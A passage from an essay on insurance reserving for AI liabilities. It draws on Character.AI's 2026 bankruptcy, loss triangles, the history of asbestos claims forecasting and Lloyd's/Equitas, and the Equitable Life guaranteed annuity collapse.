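A defendant may also run out of money first. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company's chief executive blamed legal and regulatory problems, among others. Running costs were also a large part of the trouble, as the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) also reports a separate $20 million licence for Disney. Together, the two sums would cover about five months of losses. A judge is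 due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell the assets free of existing claims. If the court agrees, injured users will mostly have to seek payment from the sale proceeds and any insurance. Bankruptcy courts also set a deadline for submitting claims, which can lead some people to file years earlier than they otherwise would. An actuary who later studied the company's payments would see an unusual rush of claims, and payouts that depended more on the money available than on the harm.

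### A triangle for AI in December 2026

An insurer that had covered generative AI since the start of 2023 would now have four years of losses. Its triangle would have ten entries, including the figures it is about to record for 2026, and most of them would relate to a much smaller business than today's. The table assumes that use has kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the rate in Trout and colleagues' index for 2023 to 2025.

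| Year of loss | Share of all use since 2023 | Year-end figures available |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1% | 4 |
| 2024 | 4% | 3 |
| 2025 | 17% | 2 |
| 2026 | 78% | 1 |

The factor for growth between the third and fourth year-ends would come entirely from 2023 data, and 2023 accounts for only 1% of the use. The insurer could use the triangle to see how quickly customers report common, cheap failures, and whether losses for 2024 and 2025 are running above its expectations. The triangle would contain no data on claims that take more than four years to arrive, and very little on agents that work alone, since few firms used them in 2023.

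Mixing different kinds of claim would make the factors even less reliable. Suppose privacy claims grow by a factor of 1.2 after the first year-end and copyright claims by a factor of 3. If the insurer has $50 million of each at that year-end, the combined factor is 2.1. If the next year's claims at the same stage are $50 million for privacy and $100 million for copyright, the combined factor projects $315 million, while separate triangles give $360 million. But separate triangles need more data. Bornhuetter and Ferguson quote the actuary Longley-Cook, who compared statistics to a crumbly cake that falls apart if sliced in too many directions.

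Bornhuetter–Ferguson is therefore the more suitable method for AI, but the insurer has to find both of its inputs elsewhere. It could estimate expected losses from tests of the systems or from similar human errors, but it would have to take the reporting pattern from an older type of insurance. An insurer might expect $20 million of losses for 2026. If it assumes that half are reported in the first year, as they might be for a fast-reporting type of cover, it sets aside $10 million for losses still unreported at year-end. If it assumes that only 20% are reported, it sets aside $16 million. The insurer will need years of claims to learn which assumption was closer.

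### Why AI companies book less than an insurer would

AI companies don't account for unreported losses the way insurers do, so an insurer may learn little about those losses from the companies' accounts. Under US accounting standards, a company books a loss from a lawsuit only when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If it can estimate only a range, and no figure within it is more likely than the others, it books the lowest. A loss that is reasonably possible but not probable goes in the notes to the accounts, without affecting profit. Claims that nobody has made yet usually don't appear at all, unless the company thinks that someone will probably make them.

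Insurers must estimate reserves for claims that have not been reported, even though the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Loss* (1979) acknowledges that such reserves are "not subject to precise valuation". A New York law that Bornhuetter and Ferguson quote required insurers to hold reserves for all losses incurred, "whether reported or unreported".

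Suppose an AI company faces ten unrelated lawsuits, each with a 20% chance of costing it $50 million. No single loss is probable, so the company may record no liability, although it has an 89% chance of losing at least one case. An insurer that had agreed to pay for all ten would expect to lose $100 million and would reserve about that much.

The difference exists because a company with one unusual lawsuit has no similar cases from which to calculate an average, and because booking a figure could reveal to the other side how much the company is prepared to pay. Where a company faces many similar claims, such as repairs under warranty, it can estimate them together much as an insurer would. But under the rule, large legal losses tend to appear in the accounts late and all at once. Anthropic had finished the copying at issue by 2022, yet when the authors sued in 2024 it was hard to say whether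 the company would lose, or how much. By September 2025 it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

Character.AI listed "potential litigation related liabilities" among the causes of its bankruptcy, according to a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Such a company's last accounts before the filing could have shown little or nothing for those liabilities, and an insurer would have had to estimate them itself from the number of users and the kinds of harm alleged.

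## Asbestos claims and forty years of rising estimates

The chain ladder cannot project a kind of claim that insurers have never seen, and asbestos has been the most expensive example. Builders, shipyards and factories used this heat-resistant, fibrous mineral for most of the twentieth century. People who breathe the fibres can develop scarred lungs (asbestosis), lung cancer, or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest and abdomen that usually kills within two years. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) reports that by the end of 2002 about 730,000 Americans had filed claims, and defendants and insurers had paid $70 billion. Insurers had sold most of the policies covering these claims decades earlier and had charged nothing for the asbestos risk.

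### A known danger with few claims

Doctors recognised in the 1920s that asbestos caused disease. White's *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts* reports that insurers in the United States and Canada stopped selling life insurance to asbestos workers around the same time. But liability insurers kept covering the companies that made and installed asbestos. American consumption of asbestos rose from 100,000 tonnes in 1932 to a peak of about 750,000 in the early 1970s.

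One likely reason is that life insurers could see from their own records that asbestos workers were dying early, while liability insurers saw only the few claims that were filed. Workers could not sue their employers and had to rely on workers' compensation, which had strict rules and short deadlines. In some states the time limit ran from the date of exposure, so it could expire before the worker fell ill. The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) puts the average delay between first exposure and disease at 10 to 20 years for asbestosis, 20 to 30 for lung cancer and 30 to 40 for mesothelioma.

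By the 1960s the deaths were obvious. White cites a study of 370 insulation workers who had belonged to a union in 1942. Between 1963 and 1968, 113 of them died, compared with the 60 expected at normal death rates. In that decade American courts also began to hold manufacturers liable for unreasonably dangerous products even without proof of carelessness. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker became the first user of asbestos products to win damages from the large manufacturers at trial. Another 25,000 suits followed over the next ten years.

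Plaintiffs' lawyers then found evidence that the main producers had known of the danger since the 1930s and kept it secret. Juries responded with punitive damages, which insurance often doesn't cover, so many defendants settled. Settlements spared the lawyers the cost of a trial and made it profitable to look for more clients. Lawyers arranged mass X-ray screenings and sued on behalf of anyone with scarring or thickening in the lungs or their lining. White cites estimates that two-thirds to nine-tenths of claimants had no impairment.

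### How old policies came to owe more

Courts also increased what insurers owed under old policies. White gives the example of a worker who breathed asbestos in 1955 and learned in 1985 that he had asbestosis. Many states treated the fibres as injuring him continuously, so he could claim under any policy the manufacturer had held over those 31 years. If the manufacturer had bought $1 million of cover each year, up to $31 million was available for injuries like his.

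Other rulings weakened the limits on each policy. Product liability insurance has an aggregate limit, a cap on the total the insurer pays for all claims. Cover for accidents on a firm's premises or during its operations usually limits only the payment for each occurrence. Suppose 1,000 workers each win $50,000 from a company with a $1 million limit. Under an aggregate limit, the insurer pays $1 million. If a court moves the claims to the premises and operations cover and counts each worker as a separate occurrence, the insurer pays $50 million. White reports that two insurers paid about $1 billion each because of small policies they had sold years before to a distributor of asbestos insulation.

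Bankruptcies then moved the claims to new defendants. In many states a defendant can owe the whole award if the others fail to pay. If five companies each owe $200,000 of a $1 million award, and three go bankrupt and pay nothing, the other two may owe $500,000 each. The Supreme Court rejected two large asbestos class settlements, in 1997 and 1999. The American Academy of Actuaries counted 28 asbestos bankruptcies from 2000 to 2002, while earlier three-year periods had between three and eight. Lawyers turned to companies that had only used asbestos or owned buildings containing it, including the baby food maker Gerber. The number of defendants grew from about 300 in 1982 to at least 8,400 in 2002.

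### Forecasting from exposure

Since most of the people who would fall ill had not yet done so, actuaries started from everyone who had breathed the fibres:

1. Estimate how many people worked with asbestos, when they started and how heavily they were exposed.
2. Apply disease rates by time since first exposure, taken from medical studies.
3. Multiply the cases by the share of patients who claim, which actuaries call the *propensity to sue*.
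4. Multiply the claims by the average cost, including legal fees and future inflation.
5. Divide the cost among the years of exposure and compare each year's share with the insurance in force.

Suppose 100,000 people began working with asbestos in 1960, half of those who develop cancer make a claim, and each claim costs $200,000. The disease rates in the table are invented for illustration.

| Years since first exposure | Share who develop cancer | Cases | Claims | Cost |
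|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 0.1% | 100 | 50 | $10 million |
| 20–29 | 0.4% | 400 | 200 | $40 million |
| 30–39 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 500 | $100 million |
| 40–49 | 0.5% | 500 | 250 | $50 million |
| Total | 2.0% | 2,000 | 1,000 | $200 million |

By the end of 1979, insurers would have seen only 5% of the eventual cost. The method can project the other 95% because it relies on medical studies for the timing.

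*Impact of Current Tort Environment on Asbestos Reserves* (Biggs, 2010) gives the example of an insurer that covered 10% of a company's losses between $1 million and $6 million in 1980. If $4 million of the losses belong to that year, the insurer owes 10% of the $3 million above $1 million, or $300,000. If a court assigns $6 million or more to 1980, the insurer owes its maximum of $500,000.

Claims for milder, non-cancer conditions were harder to fit into this scheme. Lederer (2005), in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*, explains that doctors had no accepted model linking these claims to the dose of asbestos. Forecasters therefore multiplied the expected cancer claims by the past ratio of non-cancer to cancer claims, although that ratio kept changing.

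### The Manville forecasts

Lederer was chief financial officer of the Manville Trust, which took over the claims against Johns-Manville. The company, the largest American asbestos producer, had gone bankrupt in 1982. The trust began work in 1988 and had received 691,786 claims by September 2005. The table compares the forecasts that Lederer described to the US Senate. Those from 1993 onwards count only future claims.

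| Year of forecast | Claims expected | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 45,000 | 30,000 to 120,000 |
| 1986 | | 83,000 to 100,000 |
| 1993 | 302,000 | |
| 1995 | 511,000 | |
| 1997 | 550,000 | |
| 2001 | 1,422,000 | 748,000 to 2,685,000 |
| 2005 | 900,000 | 600,000 to 1,500,000 |

The 1986 forecast was meant to last until 2049, but the trust received more than 100,000 claims in its first year. It had planned to pay every claim in full, but it cut its payments to 10% of each claim's value in 1990 and to 5% in 2001.

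Alexander Walker, who made the 1983 forecast, had warned that the total could exceed 600,000 if many people with only slight changes on their X-rays filed claims. Lederer counted 573,000 non-cancer claims, about 85% of all claims from people exposed in the United States. Walker had identified the scenario that came true and estimated its size well, but gave it too little weight in his central forecast.

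### Illness was easier to predict than lawsuits

Lederer also compared three of the forecasts with the claims that had arrived by 2005.

| Year of forecast | Cancer claims | Non-cancer claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 77% above forecast | 163% above forecast |
| 1997 | 40% above forecast | 12% above forecast |
| 2001 | 8% below forecast | 22% below forecast |

The cancer forecasts were more accurate than the non-cancer forecasts in two of the three cases. The exception is the 1997 forecast, but its error for non-cancer claims was small partly by luck, because filings surged and then collapsed.

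Those swings are the best evidence that claiming behaviour, not the spread of disease, drove the totals, because disease rates don't change that quickly. Austern (2002), the trust's general counsel, reported that filings fell from 51,057 in 1996 to 23,674 in 1997, after the trust began auditing X-rays. The audits ended in 1999, and filings reached 89,438 in 2001. The trust then tightened its medical criteria and reduced most payments, and by 2005 Americans were filing claims at a rate of fewer than 20,000 a year.

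Austern blamed the "medical model", which assumed that people would fall ill, see a doctor and then find a lawyer, but many claimants had met a lawyer first, at a screening.

White reports that in 1986 Britain had four times as many mesothelioma cases per head as the United States, but only a fifth as many asbestos lawsuits. British plaintiffs had to pay the other side's costs if they lost, could not hire a lawyer for a share of the winnings, and could not collect punitive damages from manufacturers. An actuary who knew the disease rates exactly, but assumed that people in one country claimed as often as people in the other, would still have been badly wrong about the cost.

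The first step also failed. Milliman's *Asbestos* (2002) reports that the trust's first study assumed 18 to 20 million exposed workers, but the trust later believed the number was above 80 million and possibly above 100 million. Cancer claims did not exceed the forecasts by nearly as much, which suggests that most of the additional people had breathed relatively little asbestos. They mattered mainly because they too could claim for minor lung changes.

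### Who would pay the bill

Milliman, an actuarial firm, estimated in 2001 that asbestos claims would eventually cost $275 billion. It expected 1.1 million claimants, an average of about $250,000 each across all defendants, including legal costs. According to figures in Biggs, its competitor Tillinghast, later part of Towers Watson, expected about as many claimants but a lower total.

| Who pays ($ billion) | Milliman | Tillinghast |
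|---|---|---|
| US insurers | 70 | 60 |
| Other insurers | 30 | 62 |
| Defendants themselves | 175 | 78 |
| Total | 275 | 200 |

The two firms' estimates of the cost to insurers outside the United States differed by a factor of two, and their estimates of the cost to defendants differed by more. How the cost is divided depends on which policies courts will enforce, which no one can learn from a medical study.

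Milliman later raised its estimate for US insurers from $70 billion to $85 billion because it expected them to pay a larger share of the same $275 billion total. Biggs explains that in 2001 Milliman had expected claims outside product liability cover to be insignificant, and that new defendants had since brought their own insurance into the litigation.

Cost per claim also depended heavily on the law. White describes a settlement that paid $263,000 to plaintiffs from Mississippi, where courts favoured them, and $14,000 to plaintiffs from Pennsylvania or Ohio with the same disease. Even in 2010, after decades of data, forecasters disagreed about what US insurers still had to pay. An estimate by the consultancy Bates White implied less than $20 billion, while Milliman's implied about $40 billion. They differed mainly because Bates White expected payments from bankruptcy trusts to reduce what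 solvent defendants owed, though Biggs saw no sign that this was happening.

Assumptions about claiming behaviour were therefore the largest source of error in forecasts of the number of claims, at least until filings by people without cancer collapsed after 2003. Insurers' costs kept rising after that, and the larger sources of error were then the law and the cost of mesothelioma cases. Forecasts of disease rates were the most accurate.

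### Estimates that followed the losses

AM Best, an American agency that rates insurers' finances, publishes the most widely quoted estimates of what US insurers will eventually pay for asbestos claims after recovering money from reinsurers.

| Date of estimate | Total | AM Best's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $40 billion | |
| May 2001 | $65 billion | Bankruptcies, new defendants, reopened policy limits |
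| December 2009 | $75 billion | Persistently high losses, a shift away from product cover, more mesothelioma claims |
| December 2012 | $85 billion | About $2 billion of new losses a year, with no end in sight |
| November 2016 | $100 billion | Continuing losses, new treatments and changing legal strategies |
| December 2025 | $100 billion | No change |

Insurance Journal (2001) reports that in the mid-1990s most of the industry expected asbestos claims to level off and decline by the end of the decade, and was more worried about pollution. AM Best has since lowered its estimate for pollution and other environmental claims from $56 billion to $46 billion.

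The increases in AM Best's estimates look more like delayed reactions to losses than forecasts of them. Figures in its presentation *Asbestos and Pollution* (Altonji, 2010) imply that insurers had booked about $66 billion by the end of 2008, more than the $65 billion AM Best estimated they would pay in total. AM Best raised the estimate a year later. In 2016, Insurance Journal reported that insurers had funded nearly $85 billion, almost exactly the old estimate, and that AM Best had added $15 billion.

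This makes the current figures less reassuring than they seem. Sochurek (2025), of the claims consultancy KCIC, notes that in 1994 insurers had funded only 33% of their asbestos and environmental liabilities, counting both payments and reserves. By the end of 2024 they had funded 97%, according to AM Best's *Best's Special Report*, and about $3 billion of the asbestos estimate remained unfunded. But insurers booked $1.5 billion of asbestos losses in 2024, 37% more than the year before. At that rate, their total asbestos losses will reach the $100 billion estimate around the end of 2026.

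Insurers limited or dropped asbestos cover decades ago, so almost all of the $1.5 billion they added to reserves in 2024 corrected earlier estimates that were too low. Reserves still fell that year because insurers paid out $1.8 billion.

S&P's figures for the same year are lower, as Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025) reports.

| Asbestos in 2024 | S&P | AM Best |
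|---|---|---|
| Reserves at year-end | $12.4 billion | $14.5 billion |
| New losses booked | $1.27 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Rise in new losses from 2023 | 29% | 37% |
| Paid | $1.49 billion | $1.8 billion |

The gap probably exists because the two firms count different liabilities. AM Best adds its own data to the insurers' official filings. Biggs noted that AM Best's 2009 total included $3 billion to $4 billion that two groups had passed to affiliates abroad. A simple sum of American filings, net of reinsurance, would omit these liabilities. Biggs's compilation of filings for 2009 showed reserves about $2 billion below AM Best's, roughly the same gap as in 2024. Both firms agree that losses rose sharply while reserves fell.

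### Lloyd's and the people who backed it

Lloyd's of London sold much of the insurance that American asbestos companies bought. Lloyd's is a market of syndicates, and at the time their capital came mostly from wealthy individuals called Names, who were personally liable for claims.

Each syndicate formally lasted one year. After three years it closed its accounts by paying a premium to a later year's members, who took over any claims still to come. Wilkinson and Hertz (1998), in *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal*, point out that an underwriter with asbestos claims might not know the true result for decades. Through a chain of handovers, a person who joined in 1985 could have to pay claims on a policy sold in 1955. If a handover premium was too low, the newcomers paid the difference.

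Lloyd's lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992. Asbestos and pollution claims caused part of the loss, and so did the syndicates' practice of reinsuring one another against the same catastrophes. Many Names sued, and others stopped underwriting. In 1996 Lloyd's offered them a settlement worth about £3.2 billion and moved all business from 1992 and earlier into a new company, Equitas. Lloyd's, firms in the market and the Names together paid Equitas a premium of £14.7 billion to take over the claims.

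This separated the old losses from the new market, though not completely. If Equitas could pay only 70% of each claim, policyholders would have to pursue the original Names for the rest, and some of the Names from the 1960s were likely to be dead or bankrupt. Certain American trust funds also backed both old and new policies, so the new market might have had to refill them or give up much of its US business. Equitas had little room for error. Milliman reports that Equitas increased its asbestos provision by $2.5 billion in the year to March 2001, after a similar increase the year before.

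In 2006 National Indemnity, part of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, agreed to reinsure all of Equitas's liabilities and to provide up to $7 billion of cover on top of reserves of $8.7 billion (Insurance Journal, 2006). In return it received nearly all of Equitas's assets and a contribution from Lloyd's. Berkshire could invest the money for years before paying it out, which made the deal attractive even if claims turned out somewhat worse than expected.

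According to Equitas, the High Court approved a transfer in June 2009 that ended the Names' liability under UK law. By then the Names, Lloyd's and its firms had borne much of the loss, and Berkshire had taken on the next layer. But Berkshire's cover is capped, and if claims exceed the cap, the companies that bought the policies and the people with claims against them will bear the rest.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

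AI has some of the features that made asbestos so expensive. Hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots before anyone could study their long-term effects. The law is also unsettled. The state suits against OpenAI challenge the design of its product, much as the asbestos suits did after courts relaxed the requirement to prove negligence.

White considers the number of defendants the main difference between asbestos and other mass injury litigation. No earlier case had more than about a dozen, whereas asbestos had thousands, so lawyers could keep replacing bankrupt defendants with solvent ones. AI has few large developers but many deployers. If a developer filed for bankruptcy, as Character.AI did in October 2026, injured people could sue the firms that had built its model into their products. Even if the developer survived, a deployer whose contract limits its recovery to a year's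 fees could pass little of the cost back to the developer.

AI differs substantially from asbestos, however. The AI lawsuits filed so far came between four months and three and a half years after the harm, although that range excludes anyone who has yet to sue. A developer can also correct or withdraw a model within days of learning about a fault, whereas asbestos stayed in buildings and in people's lungs. Insurers could therefore raise prices or add exclusions after losing a few years of premiums instead of several decades' worth, but only if someone recognises the harm early.

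Chatbot logs are another difference between AI and asbestos claims, but they may not favour insurers. Asbestos workers seldom knew whose product had made them ill, so courts accepted co-workers' memories of which brands they had seen at work. In lead paint cases, courts did not relax the rules, and plaintiffs mostly lost because they couldn't identify the manufacturer. Chatbot logs can show exactly which model a person used and the answers they received. This would protect companies that had nothing to do with an injury but make it easier for plaintiffs to win against those that did.

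Past predictions of another asbestos are also a reason for caution. White describes lawyers' hopes that suits over lead paint, guns and fast food would grow as large, but none had come close by 2004. In 1998 Wilkinson and Hertz feared that the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, would produce claims under decades of old policies. They quoted an estimate of up to $3.5 trillion for repairs and litigation worldwide, but no wave of claims on that scale followed.

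### AI harms that could stay hidden

Psychological harm to children may be one of the AI losses that take years to emerge. A suicide can lead to a lawsuit within months, but dependence on a chatbot, or a failure to form friendships, might not show until adulthood. Many American states also pause the deadline for suing until a child turns 18, so a ten-year-old harmed in 2026 might have until the mid-2030s to sue.

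Insurers could apply the exposure method here, and developers have better records of their users than anyone had of asbestos workers. Suppose 10 million children use chatbots heavily, one in 1,000 develops a serious condition as a result, 10% of those sue, and each claim costs $500,000 including legal fees:

10 million × 0.001 × 0.1 × $500,000 = $500 million

All these figures are invented, and the rate of illness would be the hardest to estimate because no long-term study of chatbot users yet compares with the one of insulation workers. But the asbestos record suggests that the share who sue deserves as much attention as the rate of illness. Biggs's figures imply that roughly 60% of Americans with mesothelioma were claiming by 2009. If 60% of the seriously ill children sued, the cost would rise to $3 billion. If courts also accepted claims of $20,000 each from 100,000 children with milder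 distress, the cost would reach $5 billion, ten times the first estimate, even if the rate of serious illness stayed the same.

Flaws in AI-written code could stay hidden for even longer. The code may keep running in a payment system or a hospital after a developer retires the model that wrote it, much as asbestos insulation stayed in walls after factories stopped making it.

When an attacker finally exploits such a flaw, the insurers will have to work out which year's policy applies. Wilkinson and Hertz expected this dispute over the millennium bug, and thought courts might date the damage to the computer's installation or even its original programming. If a firm installed faulty code in 2026 and an attacker exploited it in 2033, eight years of policies could apply by the same reasoning, unless they covered only claims made while they were in force.

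## Equitable Life and the cost of guarantees that looked worthless

From 1957 to 1988, the Equitable Life Assurance Society, founded in 1762, sold pension policies that guaranteed how much yearly income a policyholder's savings would buy at retirement. This guarantee was the society's largest unpriced risk. It cost nothing for decades, but a court ruling in 2000 left the society owing about £1.5 billion.

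### A guarantee as an option

Suppose a saver retires with a fund of £10,000, and the insurer has guaranteed an annuity rate of 11%, or £1,100 a year for life. If the market rate is 12%, the saver takes £1,200 a year instead and the guarantee costs the insurer nothing extra. If the market rate is 8%, an income of £1,100 costs £1,100 ÷ 0.08 = £13,750, and the insurer has to find the other £3,750. In general:

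extra cost = fund × (guaranteed rate ÷ market rate − 1), or zero if the market rate is higher

The guarantee is an *option*, a right that savers can use or ignore, and they use it only when it costs the insurer money. A British actuarial textbook warned in 1965 that the insurer "cannot possibly gain from the transaction" and should guarantee only the lowest rate likely in the foreseeable future.

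Annuity rates fall when interest rates fall, because the insurer earns less on the fund. They also fall when people live longer, because the insurer has to pay them for more years. *Guaranteed Annuity Options* (Boyle and Hardy, 2003) measured both effects for a common British guarantee, which paid a 65-year-old man £111 a year for every £1,000 saved.

| Death rates used | Life expectancy at 65 | Guarantee costs money if interest rates are below | Cost per £100 of savings at 5% interest |
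|---|---|---|---|
| For annuity buyers in 1955 | 14.3 years | 5.6% | £4.45 |
| From 1979–1982, projected to 2010 | 16.9 years | 7.0% | £16.53 |
| From 1991–1994, projected to 2020 | 19.8 years | 8.2% | £29.52 |

With interest rates fixed at 5%, longer lives alone raise the cost more than sixfold. Rising share prices also raised the cost, because the guarantee applied to the whole fund. In Boyle and Hardy's example, £100 invested in British shares grows to about £1,637 over twenty years. At the cost shown in the last row, the guarantee on that fund comes to £483, nearly five times what the saver paid in.

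Interest rates also move for every policyholder at once. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 policies like the one with the £10,000 fund, and there is a 10% chance that the market rate will be 8% when they mature and a 90% chance that it will be 12%. The expected cost is £375 per policy, or £37.5 million. But the insurer will pay either nothing or £375 million. Even if it charges every customer £375, it will be more than £300 million short if the rate is 8%, and selling more policies makes the shortfall larger.

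### Why the guarantee looked worthless

Long-term interest rates in Britain averaged about 11% in the 1970s and 1980s. The guarantee would cost nothing unless interest rates fell below 6%, given the death rates then in use. Boyle and Hardy explain that British actuaries valued liabilities at a single assumed interest rate. An assumed rate of 11% gave the guarantee a value of zero, however likely rates were to fall below 6%.

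Rates had been that low for part of the 1960s, so actuaries already had a precedent. *The Evolution of the Guaranteed Annuity Rate (GAR)*, an appendix to the actuarial profession's inquiry into the Equitable, reports that at least one competitor, London Life, had guaranteed terms for future premiums in the 1920s and ran into trouble when interest rates fell in the 1930s. London Life learned from this and gave no such guarantees in the 1970s.

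The Equitable instead made its guarantees more generous. Its first contracts assumed that money would earn 4% interest once the pension began. In 1975, when rates were high, it raised this to 7% and still used the 1955 death rates for annuity buyers. Policyholders could also add money later under the old terms. *Equitable Life U.K.* (Baranoff and O'Brien, 2016) reports that some other insurers charged for such guarantees but the Equitable did not. The Equitable dropped the guarantee from new policies in 1988, but at the end of 1999 policies worth £6.7 billion still carried it, alongside £20.1 billion of similar policies without it.

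### Paying for guarantees out of bonuses

Most of the Equitable's policies were *with-profits* policies, which give savers a share of the insurer's profits as bonuses. Yearly bonuses became part of the guaranteed fund. The directors had discretion over a further *terminal bonus* at retirement, and they planned to reduce it for anyone who used the guaranteed annuity rate.

In 1998 Christopher Headdon, the society's appointed actuary, who was responsible for valuing its liabilities, explained the method to the directors with an example. In it, a policyholder has £80,000 of guaranteed savings, a terminal bonus of £20,000 and a guaranteed rate of 10%.

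| Market annuity rate | Income at the market rate | Income at 10% with the full bonus | Income the Equitable would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 9% | £9,000 | £10,000 | £9,000 |
| 7.5% | £7,500 | £10,000 | £8,000 |

At a market rate of 9%, the society would halve the terminal bonus, leaving £90,000. The guaranteed 10% of that is £9,000, the same income the policyholder would have had from the full fund at the market rate. The guarantee raises the policyholder's income only when market rates fall so far that the whole bonus is gone. Since smaller bonuses would absorb nearly all the cost, the society held no explicit reserve for the guarantees until 1998.

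The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case* describes the warnings inside the society. In late 1993, soon after market rates first fell below the guaranteed ones, an actuary named Andrew Soundy told the chief executive, Roy Ranson, that customers might think the society's approach underhand. Soundy proposed charging the cost of the guarantees to the holders of guaranteed policies as a group, but made no progress. Policyholders' annual statements, meanwhile, showed the full value of their funds, including terminal bonus.

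In September 1998, as the press took up the issue, Headdon told directors that paying the guaranteed rates on full funds could cost up to about £1.5 billion. He planned to reserve about £100 million, roughly the likely cost if the society could keep cutting bonuses. The directors therefore had a good estimate of the eventual cost almost two years before the society faced it.

### The Hyman ruling

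The society paid for a test case against a policyholder, Alan Hyman, to confirm that it could cut the bonuses. The High Court agreed with the society in September 1999, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2000. CMS Law-Now's *Court of Appeal rules against equitable life* (2000) called the ruling unexpected.

On 20 July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the directors could not give policyholders a smaller bonus for using the guaranteed rate. The contracts did not expressly forbid this, but the judges found an implied limit on the directors' discretion. They also ruled out charging the cost to the holders of guaranteed policies as a group, so Soundy's alternative would have failed too. The same day, the regulator withdrew its guidance to insurers on guarantee costs (Hansard, 2001).

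The society now needed about £1.5 billion and put itself up for sale. Collins, Dewing and Russell report in *Between Maxwell and Micawber* that the society first asked for £5 billion and later offered itself for £1 to anyone who would take on its liabilities. Nobody accepted, and it closed to new business on 8 December 2000.

### Bonuses that the assets could not support

The Scottish judge Lord Penrose observed in his *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (2004; summarised by a Treasury minister in Hansard, 2004) that the £1.5 billion bill for the guarantees should not by itself have brought down a society with £32 billion of funds. He calculated that excessive bonuses had cost the fund more than the guarantees, £1.8 billion by the end of 2000, because people whose policies matured took out more than their share of the assets.

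Most mutual insurers kept a surplus from earlier generations of policyholders for bad years. The Equitable rejected this because it thought savers should get back everything their premiums had earned. The high payouts attracted customers but left the society with little surplus. At the end of 2000 it was telling policyholders that their policies were worth £28.9 billion in total, but it had only £25.8 billion of assets to cover them.

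The accounts did not make this plain, since neither the published accounts nor the returns to the regulator counted future terminal bonuses as a liability. The society also flattered its position in other ways. For a time in the mid-1990s, it assumed that guaranteed savings would grow at 3.5% a year but discounted them at 4.5%. On those assumptions, a new premium of £100 with twenty years to run creates a liability of only about £83:

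£100 × (1.035 ÷ 1.045)²⁰ ≈ £82.50

The remaining £17.50 looks like profit on the day of the sale. One respondent to the actuaries' inquiry thought this practice might have encouraged the society to sell too much.

When the regulators pressed the society to include the guarantees in its 1998 return, it reported a liability of £1.6 billion but deducted £809 million for reinsurance. Headdon had written a side letter saying that the reinsurance would be cancelled if claims exceeded £100 million. The regulators did not see the letter, and Penrose concluded that they would have given the reinsurance less credit if they had.

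Few people inside the society were in a position to object. Ranson was the society's appointed actuary from 1982 to 1997 and also its chief executive from 1991, so for six years the same person ran the business and judged whether it was sound. Penrose found that the board had at best a limited understanding of the guarantees until late 1997. From the early 1980s, none of the non-executive directors had relevant experience of life insurance.

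### Regulators and the actuarial profession

Penrose concluded that "principally, the Society was the author of its own misfortunes". He thought the regulatory system had also failed policyholders, but that this was a secondary factor. Ministers had wanted light-touch regulation, and officials mostly reacted to what insurers reported.

The Parliamentary Ombudsman, Ann Abraham, was harsher. In 2008, after a four-year investigation, she made ten findings of maladministration against the regulators and the government's actuaries. Irwin Mitchell's *Compensation Demand Over Equitable* quotes her description of regulation before July 1998 as "passive, reactive and complacent".

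The government at first accepted five of Abraham's findings in full and four in part. It rejected her view that officials should have made Ranson give up one of his posts or examined the society more closely. Abraham replied in the Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Injustice unremedied* (2009) that Penrose had said much the same, and that ministers had quoted his report selectively. The economist Kay (2008), in *Equitable Life's lessons for the bank crisis*, thought instead that the regulators deserved credit in many respects.

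These judgments conflict less than they seem to. Penrose explained why the society failed, while Abraham asked whether officials had done their jobs. Poor supervision can be maladministration even if it is only a secondary cause of a failure. Kay noted that the society had enough assets to meet its liabilities, narrowly defined, but too few to meet policyholders' expectations. Regulators concerned only with contractual promises could therefore think they had succeeded, although their task included protecting policyholders' reasonable expectations.

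The actuarial profession held its own inquiry under Roger Corley, whose conclusions Rugland (2002) summarises in *Lessons from the U.K.* The committee found no evidence that any of the society's appointed actuaries had ignored the professional guidance of the time. It blamed a combination of open-ended guarantees, a large volume of guaranteed business and the lack of a surplus. It recommended that an outside actuary review every appointed actuary's work, though it was not sure that this would have saved the Equitable.

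That counts as much against the guidance as in favour of the actuaries. It also complicates the popular account of Ranson as an autocrat who concealed the truth. Collins and colleagues suggest he was less like Robert Maxwell, the publisher who plundered his companies' pension funds, than Dickens's Mr Micawber, who always expects something to turn up. The side letter is hard to reconcile with mere optimism, but Headdon wrote it after Ranson had left. The guarantees would have left the same shortfall in the accounts even if Ranson honestly believed that interest rates would stay high and the courts would agree.

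### What policyholders lost and received

The Equitable never became formally insolvent, and it paid the benefits it had guaranteed, but policyholders lost much of their non-guaranteed benefits. In 2001 the society cut policy values by 16%, and some people's pensions eventually fell by as much as 30%. The society's new managers attributed the cuts to falling share prices, while Penrose thought past bonuses were a driving factor.

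In early 2002 policyholders agreed to a compromise. Those with guarantees gave them up for a 17.5% increase in their policy values, and the others received 2.5% for giving up legal claims. Headdon had put the guaranteed rates on policies sold from 1975 to 1988 at about 25% above market rates in 1998, so those policyholders probably accepted less than their guarantees were worth. Later cuts took back some of the increase. The society also sued its auditors and former directors but dropped both cases after spending about £40 million.

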